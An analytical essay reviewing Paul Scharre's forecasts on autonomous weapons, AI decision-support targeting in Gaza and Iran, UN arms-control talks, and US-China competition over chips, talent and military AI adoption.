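The code is the most important evidence, because a minicomputer could also run ordinary terminal guidance and a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the Times photographed the modules in two other drones from the attacks, and that Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that they were its product. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not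 appear in the article, and it was the Ukrainian side that interpreted the code. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an outside expert, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

The drone that headlines called "fully autonomous" also may not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The tanks at one particular gas station look a lot like a specific target group under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so a Pentagon lawyer could make a decent case that the drone was semi-autonomous. The case near Bakhmut is a clear example of an autonomous weapon, but the evidence for it is much thinner.

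The drone didn't choose its victims, either. It failed to get around a building, missed the tanks and exploded nearby. Human pilots also crash drones, so a single failure proves little, but this is the kind of accident we would expect if Scharre is right about brittle software.

Together, the two cases support the general direction of his forecast but fit his explanation less well. He expected drones to make searching for targets worthwhile because they could come home, but the Molniya flies one way. Armies can afford to send such drones out on a guess because they are cheap, which was the point of his swarm articles.

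### No flash war so far

Nobody has documented a flash war, or any accidental escalation caused by autonomous weapons reacting to each other. Small Wars Journal still discusses a battlefield "flash crash" as a future risk.

Ukraine is a poor test of whether autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. Russia and Ukraine are already fighting a full-scale war, so there is less room for accidental escalation, and few of their machines choose their own targets. A better test would be a standoff between nuclear powers with autonomous ships and aircraft close together. Scharre compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Commanders can tell a human to defend the ship without starting a war, and the human will more or less understand. Scharre is not confident that an AI system would. This part of the forecast has neither come true nor failed. The great powers have so few robots that a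 decade without a clash between them isn't evidence against it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, speed reduced the human role in a different way. The Israeli military used decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, to list targets, which people then approved.

Most of what the public knows about them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that people used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

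Lavender recommends people as targets. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system used surveillance data to score most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Lowering the cutoff added names to the list, which reached 37,000 at its peak. Officers checked a sample of several hundred, found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and began to rely on it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources also said that in the war's first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

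If the 10 percent error rate held across all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve the whole list in roughly 26 eight-hour shifts. A review that short is hard to call human judgment in any useful sense.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The two sides agree that the software exists but disagree about how much officers relied on it, which outsiders can't determine without the military's records.

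Scharre understood how operators can come to trust a machine they don't have time to question, as the Patriot crews had. In a 2015 paper on "meaningful human control", he and Horowitz wrote that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target to judge whether the attack is lawful. Approving a target in twenty seconds would not meet that standard. But *Army of None* is mostly about the weapon at the end of the process, and the main danger it describes is a machine that acts without a person. In Gaza, by Abraham's account, a person approved each of the strikes that did the harm. Scharre seems to deserve half credit for foreseeing the mechanism and less for identifying what to regulate.

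### Language models in the Iran war

The United States used a newer kind of decision-support system against Iran in 2026. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports by the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces relied on Claude within hours of the Pentagon's move to blacklist its maker. Claude ran inside Palantir's military planning software, the Maven Smart System, where it helped with intelligence assessments, strike planning and combat simulations.

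Lavender reportedly did one narrow job, scoring people, and its errors can at least be counted. A language model that summarizes intelligence can mislead in ways that are harder to notice. In his March 2026 article for CNAS, Scharre warned that such models may invent facts or pick out information that confirms what analysts already believe about the enemy. That warning describes the risk better than anything in his 2018 argument. But the reports on Iran describe what Claude did, not how carefully officers checked its work, so they can't show whether the problem he described occurred.

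### What Scharre would ban

Scharre doesn't think governments will agree to ban all autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that narrower limits may work. It also argues that countries are more likely to give up a weapon that seems horrible and isn't very useful.

Scharre has three main proposals. The first is to restrict autonomous weapons that target people. The second is to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. The third is an "autonomous incidents" agreement, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for avoiding dangerous naval encounters. China once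 seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and later returned it. If the next one is armed, both countries will want to know beforehand how it responds to being seized.

The proposal on anti-personnel weapons relies on the idea that autonomy is less useful militarily against people than against equipment. Tanks, radars and missiles move fast or shoot back, so there is a strong case for automating attacks on them, while soldiers on foot are slower and humans can target them remotely. The war in Ukraine, where drones do most of the killing, fits this view poorly. Kokhanovskyy's machines reportedly hunted soldiers without a radio link, and an army whose pilots face constant jamming has good reason to want anti-personnel autonomy. Calling it "not very useful" no longer seems right, though the army may not need it, since terminal guidance and fiber-optic cables also solve much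 of the jamming problem.

The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, but a rule against targeting people would not have covered it, because the drone was searching for propane tanks.

Campaigners for a treaty think Scharre's approach asks for too little. The AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that all the component technologies already existed by 2015, which makes waiting look risky. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) focuses on accountability. Once a drone is jammed, its operators can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, but prosecutors need to show that someone intended a specific attack. The article calls for binding duties for governments and liability for the companies that build the systems. This is a good argument for rules, but it doesn't answer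 Scharre's practical point that the countries with the weapons have to agree to them.

### Two more years of talks

In November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block them.

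Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Early on the Saturday, negotiators announced that countries would "elaborate" an instrument and that experts would report back in 2028. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

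Scharre was right that a total ban was unrealistic, at least so far. His claim that narrower deals are achievable has less support. The best evidence for it is a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is welcome but not a treaty. At the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a voluntary declaration. Hiebert notes that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused. Scharre's proposals would restrict these governments less than a ban would, but they would still need these governments' agreement.

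## Competition between the United States and China in AI: "Four Battlegrounds" and what followed

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre asked what countries are competing over when they compete in AI. He drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when coal and steel output became measures of national power and oil became worth fighting over. In a March 2023 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he said it was a hypothesis that AI would change economies and armies as much as industrialization had.

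Scharre's four battlegrounds are data, compute, talent and institutions. AI systems need data and compute to learn, and skilled people to design them. Institutions, such as companies and armies, put these resources to use. He left out algorithms because they spread too quickly for any country to keep to itself.

A LessWrong book review called the title odd because the four "battlegrounds" are resources. "Battleground" suits chips and researchers reasonably well, since one country can get them at another's expense, but it doesn't suit data.

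On the podcast, Scharre named no clear leader in data, although many people expected China to win because it has more internet users and fewer limits on surveillance. He said that a company's users matter more than a country's. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. The Chinese government also restricts what companies do with personal data, because it doesn't want anyone else to have its spying powers. And data for one job rarely helps with another, so photographs of Chinese faces won't help train software to fly a fighter jet. But *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a July 2023 review, counts China's data among the book's main worries.

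### Cutting off the chips

Scharre was much more confident about compute, where he said the United States had a commanding lead. Taiwan made 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 percent of the market for the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the Biden administration used this position to restrict sales of both to China. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that without the hardware, "China simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability".

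That forecast hasn't held up. In June 2026, Scharre (2026) wrote in Foreign Affairs that the two countries had reached "essentially technological parity" in AI. In his defense, Chinese companies never lost access to the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. The US government could have set conditions when it licensed those chips for export, but it didn't. The Commerce Department didn't issue a rule on remote access until November 16, 2026, as CNAS noted, so it is too early to see an effect.

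In January 2026 the Trump administration eased its licensing policy for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and it approved direct sales to 10 Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted imports, because it wants to depend less on American technology. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

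Scharre had expected some of this. In an April 2023 op-ed for TIME, *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, he warned that the controls could speed up China's drive to make its own chips. He preferred to let ordinary Chinese companies keep buying chips made with American technology, and to block sales for military use or human rights abuses. Washington would then keep the power to cut a company off, as it had done to the telecoms firm Huawei in 2020.

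By June 2026 he wanted the government to reinstate the ban. His new argument was that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. That doesn't address his old worry about Chinese self-sufficiency, which he seems to want to handle with tighter controls on chipmaking machines, though he concedes that China has made progress with older equipment.

Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that Scharre was right in 2023 about where China was heading, although it's hard to say how much the export controls contributed. It also makes his earlier remedy less useful, since Washington can't keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing turns them away.

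It is less clear how quickly China can replace American chips. Scharre argues that it can't make leading-edge chips without foreign chipmaking machines, and Reuters notes that Chinese companies need more and more computing power even as Beijing limits imports. In October 2025 he still saw a "massive advantage" for the United States in compute. He seems to have been right that the United States led, but its lead has held back Chinese models less than he expected.

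### A few months behind

In March 2023 Scharre said that China was in many cases only a few months behind breakthroughs such as ChatGPT. In June 2026 he again put Chinese models a few months behind, but this time he described the gap as parity rather than an American lead.

He had made most of that shift by October 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to 12 months means nothing to a military that is five or ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI.

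Scharre cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by three months. The estimate isn't specific to China, and the gap may be wider for some abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber capabilities at that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed releasing some models because of their cyber capabilities, so a comparison of public models leaves out any that companies hold back.

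Scharre attributes much of China's progress to distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Distilling American models gives Chinese developers a source of data that does not depend on the size of China's population. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large-scale attempts by foreign competitors to distill their models. Scharre wants Congress to let American companies share information about these attempts without breaking antitrust law, and the government to sanction the Chinese companies responsible.

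The American companies have an obvious interest in blaming copying, and Scharre doesn't estimate how much of China's progress comes from it. But if he is right about distillation, "parity" overstates China's position. A company that relies on a rival's model can follow closely, but it will struggle to get ahead this way, and it needs the rival to keep offering access.

### What the chip controls are for

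If Chinese models are nearly as good anyway, the controls seem to have failed in their main purpose. Scharre replies that compute also limits how widely a country can use AI, because every request to a model takes up time on a chip. He compares compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two countries have the same tank design, the one with more factories can build more tanks.

So there can still be a case for chip controls even if Chinese models match American ones. But the case is stronger for limiting China's economic use of AI than its military use. Planning strikes or sorting intelligence probably takes a small share of a large country's chips, and the Chinese government can give its military priority.

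His answer is harder to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies. A large lead in computing power is an advantage, and he urges Trump not to "give up the United States' lead" by selling chips. He also thinks good policy could extend a three-month lead in models to 18 months. Overall, he seems to think the United States leads in chips but can't count on staying ahead in models for long.

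Even this milder version is a big change. In 2014 the Pentagon launched its "third offset" strategy, which aimed to use robotics and AI to make up for China's and Russia's larger forces. Scharre was then promoting robot swarms as a way to sustain American dominance. In 2023 and again in October 2025 he said the advantage lay in chips and talent. Now he writes that a strategy like the third offset will not work, because drones and AI models spread too easily.

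Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the controls for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Nvidia profits from those sales, so Huang has an interest in the outcome. But Scharre made a similar point in 2023, when he warned that the controls give companies a financial reason to design American technology out of their products.

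### Where the researchers go

Talent was the other area where Scharre saw a huge American advantage. In 2023 he wrote that China produced more top AI researchers than any other country but didn't keep them. Over half of its best AI undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and more than 90 percent of the Chinese students who moved there for a PhD stayed after graduating. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Four Battlegrounds*, he credited much of this advantage to American universities and tech companies, and wanted more funding for the universities.

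These figures can't show whether the best Chinese students still want to come to the United States, because someone who finished a PhD in 2022 probably decided to move around 2016, long before the chip controls. In October 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours that many still came and stayed, but he gave no new numbers. He also described US immigration policy as "shooting ourselves in the foot".

The progress of Chinese models is indirect evidence about talent. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have stayed within months of the American leaders, so China evidently has enough good researchers to stay that close, even if distillation makes their job easier. The flow of talent may still favor America, but so far it hasn't produced a lasting lead in models.

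### Learning to use it

Scharre now puts most weight on institutions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans invented the airplane, but that this gave the United States no meaningful advantage by World War II because the advantage came from working out how to use aircraft. Britain was the first to innovate with aircraft carriers, then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

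In 2023 Scharre considered the two militaries about even at adopting AI. Both had set up small units to bring in commercial technology, and the Pentagon had serious problems with its purchasing rules. One machine learning startup told him that it had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires. It eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, a large contractor that could handle the compliance work.

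The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and according to Scharre over one million have used them. A clerk who tried a chatbot once counts the same in that total as an analyst who uses one all day, so it is a limited measure of adoption. Scharre wants the Pentagon to track better measures, such as monthly users, how much text the models process and how much computing power is available.

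*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) examines China's rapid push to build AI into its armed forces. A related report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wanted to buy, but they are a poor guide to what its units use.

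This evidence does not show which military is ahead in the contest Scharre considers decisive. The best sign for the United States is that its forces used language models in the war with Iran, probably the first significant use of them in combat. Scharre expected China's military to have equally capable models within months, but having them would not mean it knew how to use them.

Scharre doubts a claim he often hears in Washington, that China will automate more readily because its leaders don't trust their own people. The Chinese officers he talks to are wary of AI and want humans to supervise it. He worries more that a military that feels behind will field systems it hasn't tested properly.

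Other analysts share his view that America's problem is organizational. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) calls the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological. Scharre thinks urgency can help, and points out that the Pentagon fielded 10,000 armored vehicles in about a year and a half after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007. The vehicles are a slightly misleading precedent, since soldiers could drive them without reorganizing how a headquarters works. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) was less hopeful in August. It expects a major war with a rival like China to lower most, but not all, of the barriers to adopting AI, and warns that by then it might be too late to make the necessary changes.

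### Why he won't call it an arms race

Scharre objects to the phrase "AI arms race", but is happy to talk about a technology race. Academics define an arms race as two countries raising military spending above normal levels because they are competing with each other, as the European powers did with battleships before World War I. AI didn't meet that definition, because it accounted for about 1 percent of US defense spending, according to Bloomberg's estimate from budget documents. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this share meant AI was "not even a priority".

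Scharre told the Carnegie Council in about 2024 that the defense budget follows inertia more than strategy, since ships and aircraft take decades to build. The military also has less influence over new technology than it once had. The Defense Department paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960 and pays for about 3 percent today, so it has to get AI from private companies. This is why he prefers to describe the competition as a contest to adopt AI.

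The 1 percent figure was already a couple of years old when he used it in October 2025, and it now looks out of date. The Pentagon's 2027 request for the drone group that replaced Replicator is roughly $54 billion, by CSIS's count, which is several percent of the defense budget. Not all of that is AI spending, since much of it would buy airframes, motors and explosives, and Congress may not appropriate the full amount. Still, the request is about 240 times what the group started with in late 2025.

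Whether this makes it an arms race depends on the motive. Ukraine and Iran have given the Pentagon plenty of reasons to buy drones, and those reasons have little to do with China. Scharre's distinction is still useful, but he can no longer support it by saying that the military spends almost nothing.

### Sooner than 2040

Scharre has also admitted to underestimating the speed of AI progress. In October 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that things he might have expected by 2040 were already happening, though he didn't say which things. He added that the pace continually surprised him, even after about 15 years working on the subject. The LessWrong *Book review* had credited him with avoiding claims that advances in AI disproved while *Four Battlegrounds* was in production, which was hard to do in early 2023.

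Scharre now thinks it "kind of bonkers" to deny that AI as capable as humans could transform society within a few decades. He said most people in national security still treat the idea as science fiction, much as they treated drone swarms 15 years earlier.

In the same interview, Scharre predicted that swarm warfare and combat too fast for humans to control were several decades away. If, as he admits, his forecasts for AI in general were about 15 years too late, these are probably too late as well. The error may be smaller, though, because armies also have to build the machines and reorganize around them, and he has good reasons to think that armies are slow.
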